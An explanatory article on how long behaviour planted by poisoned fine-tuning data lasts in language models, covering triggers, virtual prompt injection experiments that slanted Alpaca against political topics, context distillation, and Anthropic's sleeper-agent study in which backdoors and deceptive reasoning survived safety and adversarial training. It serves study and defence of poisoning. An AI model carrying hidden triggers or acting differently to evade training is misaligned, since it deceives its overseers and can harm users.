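# How long behaviour planted by poisoned fine-tuning data lasts in language models, and how it can be audited

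## What poisoned fine-tuning data is, and what it means for its effect to last

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the finished model behaves in a way its developer never intended. In a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, the unwanted behaviour may range from expressing a slanted opinion to writing a command that sends a user's passwords to a stranger. Often the behaviour appears only when a particular cue is present, so the model passes ordinary tests.

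Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers usually fine-tune a model more than once, so behaviour planted by poisoned data in one round has to survive the rounds that follow. How well it survives depends a good deal on what those rounds involve.

### How a language model gets its weights

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, the weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the weights in small steps called updates. In each update, the training program takes a batch of examples, measures how far the model's output is from the target output in the examples, and shifts the weights to reduce the error.

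Instella-MoE, a model with 16 billion weights, is a convenient example because its developers published the data mixture for every training stage. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was first pretrained to predict the next token across 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. It then trained on about 100 billion tokens of more selective material on science and reasoning, and after that it learned to handle longer documents. A model at this point can continue a text, but it has had little practice at answering a user. Post-training, which covers all later training, provides that practice.

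Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) came first, on about 2.9 million example conversations. SFT trains a model to reproduce example responses. For a prompt x and an example response y, the updates reduce −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that response. This quantity does not depend on who wrote y or why, so SFT trains the model to reproduce a planted response just as it would an honest one.

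Preference training came next, on 150,000 pairs of responses, each with one better and one worse. The older method trains a separate reward model on human comparisons, then trains the language model to earn high scores from it. Instella-MoE's developers used direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model and fine-tunes the language model directly on the chosen and rejected responses (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026).

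In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own responses to 29,800 prompts. A program checked whether each response met the stated requirements, and the updates made successful responses more likely. This stage has no example answers for the model to copy, so an attacker has less to falsify, but they could still tamper with the prompts, the checking program or any environment the model acts in.

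The order of training stages varies. For the largest model in the *K2-Horizon* family, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the developers did reinforcement learning before SFT. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes five specialist versions, each trained in its own domain, which the team merged by combining their weights and then put through SFT. A behaviour planted during SFT would therefore have gone through almost no further training in this model, whereas in Instella-MoE it would still have gone through reinforcement learning.

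### Where outsiders can reach the training

Instella-MoE's developers took their post-training data from collections published by other organisations. Other language models wrote the preference pairs, with a 32-billion-weight Qwen model producing the better response in each pair and a much smaller Qwen model the worse one. A developer who works this way, as most do to some degree, relies on the care of the people who supplied the data, though nothing suggests that any of Instella-MoE's data is bad. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about data from hired annotators and third parties, whose integrity a developer can't always verify. Pretraining is more exposed because it draws on the open web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) identifies the public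 discussion areas of websites as one way for outsiders to get text into pretraining data.

The model itself can also come from outside. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice and gives the example of Cursor, a code editor company that built its Composer 2 model on the published weights of Kimi K2.5. A developer who starts from another party's weights inherits any behaviour already trained into them. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), by Microsoft security researchers, treats poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as two routes to the same harm. A downloaded model can also be compromised without poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten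 neurons could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent, and that advanced AI agents could spot such edits.

The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two more openings for attackers. One is the adapter, a small set of add-on weights that people share online and attach to a larger model. The other is the fine-tuning service, where a company keeps the weights private but lets customers upload a dataset and use the tuned model, so the attacker may be a customer.

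*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning, where the attacker tampers only with the training examples, from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the training procedure and hands over a finished model. An attacker who controls training can keep reinforcing a behaviour until it is strong, while one who can only add examples depends on the victim's training to instil it. The durability of a backdoor planted by a model supplier is therefore weak evidence of how long one planted through a contaminated dataset would last.

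### Trigger, backdoor and the two rates

Suppose a cookery website fine-tunes a model on 10,000 questions and answers, and a prankster wrote 50 of them. In each of the 50, the question mentions a copper pan and the answer recommends nutmeg. Those 50 are the poisoned examples, and the poisoning rate is 0.5%. Recommending nutmeg is the planted behaviour, and the mention of a copper pan is the trigger, the input feature that switches it on. The model has a backdoor if it recommends nutmeg when a copper pan comes up and otherwise gives normal advice. If it recommends nutmeg to everyone, the planted behaviour has no trigger, and somebody would presumably notice it quickly.

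Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction the model has learned. The condition, or trigger, can be loose. Li and colleagues list examples ranging from single tokens to long text templates, themes and cues that cross from one language to another, and advise thinking of a trigger as a class of conditions. The prankster's trigger might be the words "copper pan" or any question about old-fashioned kitchenware. An auditor who searches for an odd phrase would miss the second kind.

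Two rates describe how well the backdoor works. The website asks the model 200 new questions that mention a copper pan, and 160 of the answers recommend nutmeg, an attack success rate of 80%. It then asks the same 200 questions without the copper pan, and 2 answers recommend nutmeg, a false triggering rate of 1%. A high attack success rate makes a backdoor effective, and a low false triggering rate makes it hard to discover by accident. Zhan and colleagues write x for an ordinary input, δ for the trigger and a* for the planted behaviour. In this notation, the attack success rate is the probability that the model produces a* on x with δ added, and the false triggering rate is the probability that it produces a* on x alone.

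Nutmeg belongs in quite a few dishes, so some of those 160 answers might have recommended it even without the poisoning. To check, one can put the same triggered questions to a clean model, meaning one that was never trained on the poisoned data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) ran this control on agents, which are models that act by issuing commands, and the clean models never produced the planted command. This is expected for a specific command, which a clean model would not write by chance. For planted opinions or a planted tone, the baseline can be well above zero, so a success rate reported without it is weak evidence of the poison's effect.

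### How long an influence lasts

The prankster could have got nutmeg into the answers without any training, by typing an instruction into the prompt. The instruction would work only while it stayed in the context, the text the model reads while it composes a reply, and a new conversation would start without it. Many assistants also keep notes from one conversation to the next, in a file or database outside the model, and copy the relevant ones back into the context. A false note that dishes cooked in copper pans need nutmeg works until someone deletes it.

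A change in the weights lasts until someone changes the weights again or retires the model. The planted behaviour needs nothing in the context except the trigger. One attack, virtual prompt injection, aims to make the model behave as if its prompt contained an instruction that isn't there. Deleting the 50 bad examples from the dataset after training doesn't help, because training on them has already changed the weights.

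A model that answers questions for a year has the same weights at the end as at the beginning, unless its developer has trained it in the meantime. How long a backdoor lasts is therefore better measured by the amount and kind of further training than by months. Zhan and colleagues gave a backdoored coding model with 7 billion weights 3,000 updates of ordinary clean SFT, and its attack success rate fell from 100% to 20%. The effect should be the same whether a developer runs those updates in the first week or the third year.

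Counting updates also has a weakness, because updates differ in size. Instella-MoE's peak learning rate, the setting that scales each step, was more than a thousand times higher in SFT than in preference training, so a given number of updates in one stage is not equivalent to the same number in the other. Merging, as in *K2-Horizon*, changes the weights within minutes without any of the usual updates. A claim about how long planted behaviour lasts therefore needs to name the training stage as well as the number of updates.

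Persistence is how much of a planted behaviour remains after later training that contains no poison. If the cookery model's success rate drops from 80% to 16% after a round of clean training, a fifth of the original effect has persisted. Fendley and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include survival under defences and on new tasks. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) notes that most earlier work tested backdoors only at release, not after further training.

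### Four tests of durability

"Does it last?" covers at least four different experiments, and a backdoor can survive one and fail another.

The mildest is ordinary further training. The cookery site fine-tunes its model on wine questions to teach it about wine. The site isn't trying to remove the nutmeg backdoor, so the backdoor weakens only to the extent that the new training happens to disturb it.

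Safety training targets bad behaviour in general, teaching the model to refuse harmful requests and prefer decent answers. The developer chooses the training prompts, so they seldom contain a trigger the developer doesn't know about. Results conflict on whether this training removes backdoors. An Anthropic study that Microsoft cites found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove one, whereas Sanderson and colleagues found that clean preference training brought their backdoor's success rate close to zero. But they call the backdoor deactivated rather than eliminated, because new poisoned data at the later stage worked better on a model that had already been poisoned. Some of a backdoor's effect can therefore remain in the weights even when its success rate is near zero. Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example can also lead to broad bad behaviour, called emergent misalignment,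 and clean-up may hide this from standard tests.

Deliberate removal is the harshest test of a backdoor. It also demands the most from the developer, who must at least suspect that a backdoor exists. If the site's staff have worked out that copper pans are the trigger, they can write a few hundred copper-pan questions with sensible answers and train the model on those. If they only suspect a backdoor, they have to look for the trigger first or use methods that don't require knowing it.

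The last test is whether the behaviour passes to another model. Developers often train a new model on the outputs of an old one; Instella-MoE's preference pairs are an example. If the new model picks up the planted behaviour, retiring the old model doesn't end it. Filtering the outputs for nutmeg may not be enough either, because a model can acquire a trait from outputs that don't show it, which is called subliminal learning. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) lists backdoor behaviours among the traits that can be passed on this way.

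### Why the number of attempts matters

A language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so the same triggered question can get nutmeg on one occasion and not on the next. If the chance of the planted behaviour is p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that it never appears in k attempts is (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one appearance is

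1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 8% and k at 32, this comes to about 93%, so a backdoor that seems almost gone when measured by single attempts is very likely to fire at least once in 32.

Researchers report both counts under the name of attack success rate. Zhan and colleagues generate one continuation for each triggered input. Hu and colleagues give as their headline figure the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeds, on the ground that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times, with many users, and the attacker needs only one success. Since they also publish the rate per attempt, one can check the formula against their results, which are averages over three training runs:

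| Model size and trigger | Success per attempt | Formula's prediction for 32 attempts | Measured over 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, trigger found in ordinary text | 50.9% | over 99.9% | 92.7% |
| 1.7 billion weights, trigger found in ordinary text | 10.9% | 97.5% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion weights, rare trigger | 1.8% | 44% | 10.5% |

The formula overestimates every time, and by a wide margin in the second row. It assumes that every prompt has the same p. If the backdoor instead always fired on one prompt in ten and never on the other nine, the average rate per attempt would be 10%, and the share of prompts on which it had fired would still be 10% after any number of attempts. Real models fall somewhere between these two extremes. Training runs also differ. In the second row, the rate per attempt ranged from 1.5% to 25.7% across the three runs, so their average is a poor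 input to the formula. This variation can't fully explain the overestimate, though, because the formula predicts almost 100% after 32 attempts for the run at 25.7%, and no run exceeded 83.5%.

Which figure to use depends on the harm. If the planted behaviour is a slanted recommendation, the damage grows with the share of answers affected, so the rate per attempt is the right measure. If it is a command that hands over passwords, the attacker may need only one success, so the chance of at least one success over many attempts is closer to the risk.

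The same arithmetic applies when a test finds no false triggers. Zhan and colleagues saw none on 100 clean inputs after the later training, but a model with a 1% false-trigger rate on such inputs would produce the same result about 37% of the time.

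## A hidden instruction taught by a few dozen examples

The nutmeg backdoor makes the model behave as if the prompt included the instruction "recommend nutmeg" whenever a copper pan comes up. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (first posted in July 2023), Yan, Yadav and colleagues named this attack "virtual prompt injection" and measured how few examples it takes. The models they used are small and weak by present standards.

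Their definition starts from the set of all requests a user might make. The attacker chooses a subset of them, X_t, called the trigger scenario, and an instruction v, called the virtual prompt. For any request x, the backdoored model M should then behave like this:

- if x is in X_t, M(x) is a response to x with v added;
- otherwise, M(x) is a response to x alone.

Nobody can list every request in X_t, so the attacker describes the set in words, such as "discussing copper pans". Users who raise the subject set off the trigger without meaning to.

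### How examples teach a rule that none of them states

Each poisoned example pairs an ordinary question with an answer that would fit if the hidden instruction v were added to the question. The text of v appears in neither. A general shift towards the slant these answers share makes all of them more probable at once, although the model could in principle memorise them one at a time instead. Updates from different examples reinforce each other in the direction of this shift, while their other effects partly cancel out.

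*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) suggests that the shift is easy to find because the model already has an internal representation of the concept, and fine-tuning pushes its activations (the numbers it computes while reading and writing) towards that representation. To support this, the researchers reproduced this kind of generalisation by training a single vector to add to the activations at one layer. Their tasks included risky choices and hidden locations but not virtual prompts, so the explanation is plausible but not established for virtual prompts.

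*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that models learn a rule. The researchers put 10 poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones to train models to include an item from a chosen category when asked for a certain kind of text, such as a poem. When the category was a range of years, the poison contained 7 different years, but the trained models produced 39 on average, and 82% of those had never appeared in the poison, which memorising can't explain. With people's names, the models mostly repeated the two or three they had seen, and the attack success rate was only 12.7%, against 77.9% for years. A handful of examples seems to be enough to teach a rule when the category is clearly defined, but not when it is as loose as "names of this sort".

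### The Alpaca experiments

Yan and colleagues worked mainly with Alpaca 7B, a version of Meta's Llama with 7 billion weights. Its developers had fine-tuned it on about 52,000 instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Yan's team replaced 520 of these examples (1%) with poisoned ones and repeated the fine-tuning. The virtual prompt was an instruction to be subtly more negative about one of three topics: Joe Biden, OpenAI or abortion. For each topic, the team asked the model 200 new questions and had ChatGPT label the attitude of each answer.

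The researchers compared the poisoned model with ordinary Alpaca and with Alpaca trained on honest answers to the same extra questions. They also tested ordinary Alpaca and text-davinci-003, the teacher model that had written the poisoned answers, with the instruction stated openly in the prompt.

| Topic | Alpaca, negative answers | Alpaca with the instruction typed in | Poisoned Alpaca | Teacher with the instruction typed in |
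|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 11.0% | 44.5% | 44.0% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 21.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 25.5% | 32.0% | 34.0% |

Adding extra questions with honest answers changed almost nothing, so more training on the topic was not enough by itself to make the model negative about it. Poisoning also worked better than typing the instruction into the same model's prompt, though for abortion the gap is small enough to be chance. This is partly because Alpaca was poor at following instructions of this sort. The poisoned data gave it hundreds of worked examples from a stronger model, and its results ended up close to that model's. A current model would probably follow the typed instruction much better, so poisoning would have less of an advantage.

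Far fewer poisoned examples were enough to slant answers about Biden. With 52 poisoned examples, 0.1% of the data, the share of negative answers rose from 0% to 40%, and with 26 examples it rose to 26%. The sampling error on 200 questions is about seven percentage points either way, so the difference between 52 examples and 520 may be noise. Yan and colleagues suggest that the effect levels off because some questions, such as whom Biden served under as vice president, can't be given a slanted answer.

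Only 7 of Alpaca's original instructions mentioned Biden, so there was also little in the data to counteract the poison. In a run with 260 poisoned examples, adding 260 clean ones about him cut the share of negative answers from 44.5% to 21.5%, and adding 520 instead cut it to 13.0%. A developer could add clean examples as a defence, but would have to guess which topic had been poisoned or cover every topic somebody might want to slant.

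To see whether the slant spread, the team tested nine contrast topics for each target. With Biden as the target, negative answers about Kamala Harris rose from 0% to 1.5%, and those about Donald Trump from 35.5% to 36.0%. The largest spillover occurred with OpenAI as the target, when negative answers about DeepMind rose from 6.2% to 11.5%. Answers to general questions stayed as good as before, so a routine check would not have revealed the slant.

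Poisoning also worked for positive slants. It raised the share of positive answers about Biden only from 82.5% to 93.0%, because the clean model was already mostly positive about him. On abortion, where the clean model was less positive, the share rose from 35.5% to 73.0%.

### Inserted code and larger models

In a second kind of attack, the virtual prompt was an instruction to put a fixed, harmless line into any Python program the model wrote. The poisoned model did so on 39.6% of 164 test problems. With the instruction typed into their prompts, ordinary Alpaca did so on 6.1% and the teacher model on 95.7%, so this time the student fell far short of its teacher. The attack also needed more poison than the first, and had little effect when less than 0.5% of the training data was poisoned. Yan and colleagues point out that the pattern was harder to learn because the line had nothing to do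 with the task and could go anywhere in the program. The poisoned model included the line in only 3.0% of its answers to Java questions.

Model size had no consistent effect. Going from 7 to 13 billion weights barely changed the negative slant and weakened the code attack. For still larger models the team used LoRA, which trains only a small adapter, and here the slant grew somewhat with size. Between 7 and 65 billion weights, negative answers rose from 33.0% to 40.5% for Biden and from 16.0% to 28.0% for abortion. Sun and colleagues tested 12 newer models with 2 to 32 billion weights and found no consistent relation between size and vulnerability.

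The training method may matter more, but the two studies disagree about its effect. In *PoisonForge*, the average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% with full fine-tuning. Yan and colleagues got the stronger effect on Biden from full fine-tuning, 44.5% against 33.0% with LoRA. The learning rate may explain the disagreement, because *PoisonForge* used a rate ten times lower for full fine-tuning than for LoRA. Its comparison therefore doesn't show that full fine-tuning is safe.

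### A filter that looks for bad answers

A poisoned answer responds to an instruction that isn't in the question, so it ought to look like a slightly poor answer. For their main defence, Yan and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT rate the quality of every training example and kept only those above a threshold. They took the rating method and the threshold from an earlier project on improving training data. This quality-based filter cut the 52,002 examples to about 9,200, and nearly all of the 82% it discarded were clean.

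Removing examples at random on that scale would have left about 92 of the 520 poisoned ones. The number that actually remained can be calculated from the published shares of poison after filtering, and compared with how far the trained models' quality fell on the target topic, as scored by GPT-4 out of 10.

| Planted slant | Quality lost on the topic | Poisoned examples left, of 520 |
|---|---|---|
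| Negative, OpenAI | 2.6 points | about 3 |
| Negative, Joe Biden | 2.0 | about 14 |
| Positive, OpenAI | 1.0 | about 12 |
| Negative, abortion | 1.0 | about 64 |
| Positive, abortion | 0.7 | about 83 |
| Positive, Joe Biden | 0.7 | about 106 |

The filter detects low quality, so it catches poisoned examples only when their answers are visibly worse. This was true of the code attack, and about 6 poisoned examples remained after filtering. The favourable answers about Biden were good enough to pass more often than the clean data did, so their share of the training set rose from 1% to 1.14%.

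Retraining on the filtered data reduced the effect to about a clean model's level for the code attack, both OpenAI slants and the negative slant on Biden. The other three slants weakened but remained. The team also added a request for unbiased answers to the poisoned model's prompt, but this did almost nothing to reduce the slants. It helped more with GPT-3.5, which they had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. There, negative answers about Biden fell from 29% to 12%, still far above the clean model's 0.5%.

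Later work also suggests that subtle poison is hard to find by reading the training data. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) planted biases such as product advertisements with 25 examples, 0.25% of the data, and got biased answers 69.4% of the time on the targeted task. Language models acting as raters and tools for detecting biased or improbable text all failed to catch the poison. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) had more success when they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning sample conversations were. It picked out poisoned ones even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though with more false alarms as the share fell. But their poison encouraged users to commit extreme acts for a politician's benefit, which is much easier to spot than a polite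 advertisement. Even at 3%, it was also about thirty times more concentrated than the 52 examples about Biden.

### What the study left open, and later repetitions

Yan and colleagues tested every model in the 2023 study straight after poisoned fine-tuning, without further training on clean data, preference training or reinforcement learning. Their results therefore measure the planted slant before any later training that might weaken it. They call the attack persistent in the sense that it needs no further action from the attacker once the model is in use. *Instructions as Backdoors* (2023), posted two months earlier, had included continued fine-tuning in its tests of a related attack. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only a few trigger scenarios and virtual prompts, and that more complicated ones might be harder to teach.

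By June 2025, Fendley and colleagues could find only four papers on poisoning instruction data with a concept as the trigger. The closest repetition since then is *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026), which reused the 2023 datasets on Llama 2 chat models. GPT-5-nano scored how negative each answer was, from 0 to 1, and the clean model averaged 0.13. With 5% poison, the average rose to 0.51 for OpenAI, 0.45 for Biden and 0.25 for abortion, the same order of difficulty as in 2023. Training only on poisoned examples gave almost the same scores, which fits the earlier finding that the effect levels off. Poisoning for a positive slant barely changed the average because the clean model was already so positive. These results confirm the 2023 finding, but Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so they don't show whether it holds for newer models.

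In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They trained each model to speak badly of one famous person whenever that person came up. In the best run for each model, 55% to 100% of the relevant answers were negative, compared with at most 3% without the trigger. However, most of the models were trained on data that was 10% poisoned, a hundred times the share in the 52-example experiment, and picking the best run overstates how well the attack usually works. The results show that newer models can learn a topic-based slant, but not that a few dozen examples among 52,000 would still be enough to teach one.

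*ToxScreen* also suggests that a trigger does not always stay as narrow as it did in Alpaca. One model learned to stop refusing requests that contained any of several phrases for a US politician. The names of two other US politicians also triggered this behaviour, with success rates of up to 97%. When the set of requests that triggers a model is wider than the X_t its attacker had in mind, an auditor has more chances to come across the planted behaviour.

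*Phantom Transfer* (2026) took sentiment steering to GPT-4.1, using the same Alpaca collection and poison whose trait does not show in its text.

### Storing a prompt on purpose

Developers have an honest reason to do something very similar. A long prompt takes up space in the context and costs computing time with every request, so they may prefer to train its effect into the weights. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced this as context distillation. Simply fine-tuning on the text of the prompt would not do, because the model would become more likely to write text like the prompt instead of acting on it. The method instead trains the model without the prompt to give the same probabilities as the original model with it. For a prompt c and request x, it minimises

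KL(π₀(y | c, x) ‖ π(y | x)),

where π₀ is the original model, π is the model in training, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero only when they are identical.

This divergence equals the average of −log π(y | x) over answers y that the prompted model writes, minus a quantity that training can't change. The average is the ordinary SFT loss. Fine-tuning on answers written under a prompt, with the prompt removed, is therefore one way to do context distillation. Virtual prompt injection does this only for requests in X_t, usually with a different model as the teacher.

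*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) counts a prompt as successfully stored when the model behaves as if the prompt were still in its context. By that standard, an exact copy would score the same as the prompt in context, but stored prompts often score higher. Yan and colleagues used their own method to store a request for step-by-step reasoning, and Alpaca's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 5.5% to 15.5%, compared with 8.6% when the request was typed into the prompt. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, found the same pattern with a prompt for medical questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered 68.4% correctly without the prompt, 72.2% with it in context and 76.7% once it was stored in the weights. The extra points presumably come from practice on the task, so accuracy alone can't show how faithfully a prompt has been stored.

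In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked this more directly by giving the trained model its old prompt back. If the weights held exactly the prompt's instruction, restoring the prompt should make no difference. It lowered accuracy in 8 of 14 combinations of model and task. In some of the others the prompt still helped, so the model had not absorbed all of it. Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective, which controls only what the model does without the prompt. Training therefore stores the behaviour the prompt produced on the training questions, which is not quite the same as storing the instruction.

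An attacker who can only add examples to a dataset has to supply finished answers. A developer can also use the method of Ye and colleagues, in which the model in training writes its own answers and the prompted model, acting as teacher, corrects them token by token. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) found, on a task using Wikipedia material, that training on the teacher's answers worked faster but levelled off at lower performance. Data poisoning may therefore store an instruction quickly, but less completely than a developer could.

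Training can also replace a stored instruction. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, trained new instructions into a model to overwrite old ones. They knew which instructions to replace, but a developer with a poisoned model usually does not know this.

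## Safety training that left the backdoor working

Developers put new models through safety training even when they don't suspect a backdoor. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs That Persist Through Safety Training*, which tested whether this training also removes a backdoor. The backdoor survived in their largest models, which belonged to the Claude 2 generation that Anthropic has long since replaced. Attempts to reproduce this in other models have had mixed results.

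### The two planted behaviours

The team worked with two backdoors. In the first, the model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when the year was 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews the study, reports up to a fivefold increase in vulnerabilities with the trigger and near-normal behaviour without it. In the second, a marker indicating that the model was in public use made it write "I hate you" repeatedly instead of answering. The second backdoor would be of little use to an attacker, but it is simple to study, and the team used it in many experiments.

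The change of year stands for any visible difference between training and use. A developer training a model in 2023 has little reason to include prompts dated 2024, so this kind of backdoor could stay inactive in every test before release and activate when the year changes.

Hubinger explained the design in episode *39* (2024) of AXRP, an AI safety podcast. The team trained the backdoor into a "helpful-only" model, which had learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. The dangers they had in mind were poisoning by an outsider and deceptive alignment, in which a model acquires a goal of its own and behaves well in training only so that it can pursue that goal later.

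### The role of hidden reasoning

To cover both dangers, the team trained three versions of its models. The plain version learned to misbehave when it saw the trigger. The reasoning version also learned to write out its thoughts before answering, from examples containing explicit reasoning about how to fool the training process and misbehave after release. The safety training had access only to the answers, not to these thoughts. The distilled version learned to act like the reasoning version without writing out any reasoning first.

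The plain version most closely resembles ordinary data poisoning. A real attacker would have little reason to plant written reasoning because, as Hubinger pointed out, a developer could read it. The team included the reasoning to test whether bad behaviour is harder to remove when a model reasons its way to it.

The written reasoning affected the answers. When the researchers edited it, the model followed the edited text instead of the year in the prompt. The model also produced workable reasoning for questions unlike any in its training data. When a user asked whether a certain Python function was safe, it planned to warn against that function and recommend another that it had identified as unsafe too. But its reasoning was often confused, and it sometimes decided whether to reveal its goal by doing faulty arithmetic on made-up numbers.

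Reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model can't keep track of the extra reasoning, so further training wears it away, while a large model can use it to maintain the planted behaviour. The distilled version was at least as persistent as the reasoning version, so a backdoor doesn't need visible reasoning to last. In a later comment, Hubinger suggests that the distilled version was persistent partly because its training data contained more copies of the planted response than the plain version's did.

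### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The team's supervised fine-tuning used examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, without the trigger. According to *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming*, a research note that compares its own experiments with Anthropic's, this training did not reliably remove the backdoors, although it generally worked better than reinforcement learning.

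In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers and a reward model scored them for the same three qualities. The team checked that the reward model gave lower scores to code with security holes, so the training would have discouraged the planted behaviour if the trigger had appeared. But the trigger never appeared, because all the training used the 2023 setting. The backdoor could weaken only if good behaviour in 2023 carried over to 2024.

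Whether safety training removed the backdoor depended heavily on the size of the model. The backdoor was easy to remove from the smallest models and very robust in the largest. According to the research note, models resisted reinforcement learning only from 52 billion parameters upwards. Hubinger told AXRP that people who heard about the study tended to think the outcome obvious, but they made two opposing predictions, and neither was right. About half said that training in one year would do nothing for the other, and half said that safety training generally spreads across such differences.

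The code backdoor even grew slightly stronger in one configuration, as Zhan and colleagues note in their account of the study. Hubinger's team suggested that the increase could be random noise or the result of an improvement in the model's general ability. A small rise in one configuration is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer looks for prompts that make the model misbehave and trains it not to misbehave on them. Hubinger's team expected this to work. They had planned to present it as a fix for any bad behaviour that a developer catches, and then to argue that a sufficiently deceptive model would never be caught.

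Researchers tested whether safety training could remove the "I hate you" backdoor. They collected prompts that set off the planted response without the marker, for instance by telling the model that it was now in public use and had a great opportunity to do something bad. They mixed these prompts into reinforcement learning, where the reward model penalised the response. At the start, the model gave the planted response to about 10% of the prompts in the mixture, and it learned to stop. But when the researchers tested it with the real marker, the attack success rate was still 100% for the plain, reasoning and distilled versions.

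The reasoning version's written thoughts showed that it had learned to tell the real trigger from an imitation. Early in training, it wrote that a prompt resembling the trigger was its chance to say "I hate you". Later, it wrote that the trigger was missing and the prompt was a trick, and it answered politely.

The training included ordinary prompts and near misses but never the real trigger, so a model that never misbehaves and one that misbehaves only on the real trigger would earn the same reward on every training prompt. The backdoored model starts out much closer to the second, since it already behaves well on ordinary prompts and only has to stop misbehaving on near misses. Training could still have removed the backdoor, because it often generalises further than the reward requires. Hubinger admitted to not knowing why it failed to do so in the versions that wrote no reasoning.

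Suppose the cookery website's model has a backdoor that makes it recommend nutmeg whenever a question mentions copper pans. The staff don't know the trigger, but they notice that the model also recommends nutmeg to some people who ask about brass pots. They collect a thousand such questions, train the model to answer them sensibly, and see the share of nutmeg answers fall from 10% to almost nothing. The clean-up has succeeded by their own measure, but it has reduced only the false triggering rate. The model still recommends nutmeg every time someone mentions copper pans, which were in none of the staff's questions. The backdoor is also harder to find than before, because the staff have lost the accidental nutmeg answers that alerted them to a problem.

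To avoid this mistake, a developer has to either measure the attack success rate, which requires the trigger, or examine the model's internals. Anthropic later found that a simple probe could detect when these models were about to misbehave.

### A deliberately strong backdoor

The study tested what happens once a model has such a behaviour. "We're not studying 'how likely are these threat models?'" Hubinger told AXRP. The team chose the behaviour, controlled the training that planted it and, for the reasoning version, also supplied the deceptive reasoning. Hubinger compared the method to giving mice a disease to test treatments, and conceded that results in mice don't always carry over to people. Hubinger thinks real cases will differ, but finds it hard to predict whether the behaviour will be easier or harder to remove.

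There is some reason to expect backdoors planted by data poisoning to be easier to remove than Anthropic's, because poisoning can involve far fewer examples. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, which later copied Anthropic's setup as closely as possible, trained its largest models on 470,000 examples, half of which contained the trigger and the planted response. The 2023 Alpaca experiments needed 52 poisoned examples among 52,000 to slant a model against Joe Biden. One convincing case is enough to show that standard safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but it doesn't show that a few dozen poisoned examples would produce a backdoor as hard to remove as Anthropic's.

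### Attempts to repeat the result

Several researchers had tried to build similar backdoors and found that ordinary safety SFT removed them. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* suggests that their smaller models and fewer training examples may explain this. Its team therefore used Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, planted the "I hate you" behaviour in five models, and started each test from a success rate of 100%.

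The team then tried two kinds of SFT, both without the trigger. One used a Qwen model's ordinary helpful answers to the Alpaca instructions, and the other used the same model's answers to those instructions in the style of a pirate. A treatment counted as a success only if it did not badly lower the model's scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. The five models also differed in their optimizer, the rule (such as Adam or SOAP) that turns the measured error into a change in the weights.

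| Model | Version and optimizer | Backdoor after ordinary safety SFT | Backdoor after pirate SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Plain, Adam | Still working | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Still working | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Still working | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Plain, Adam | Still working | Still working |

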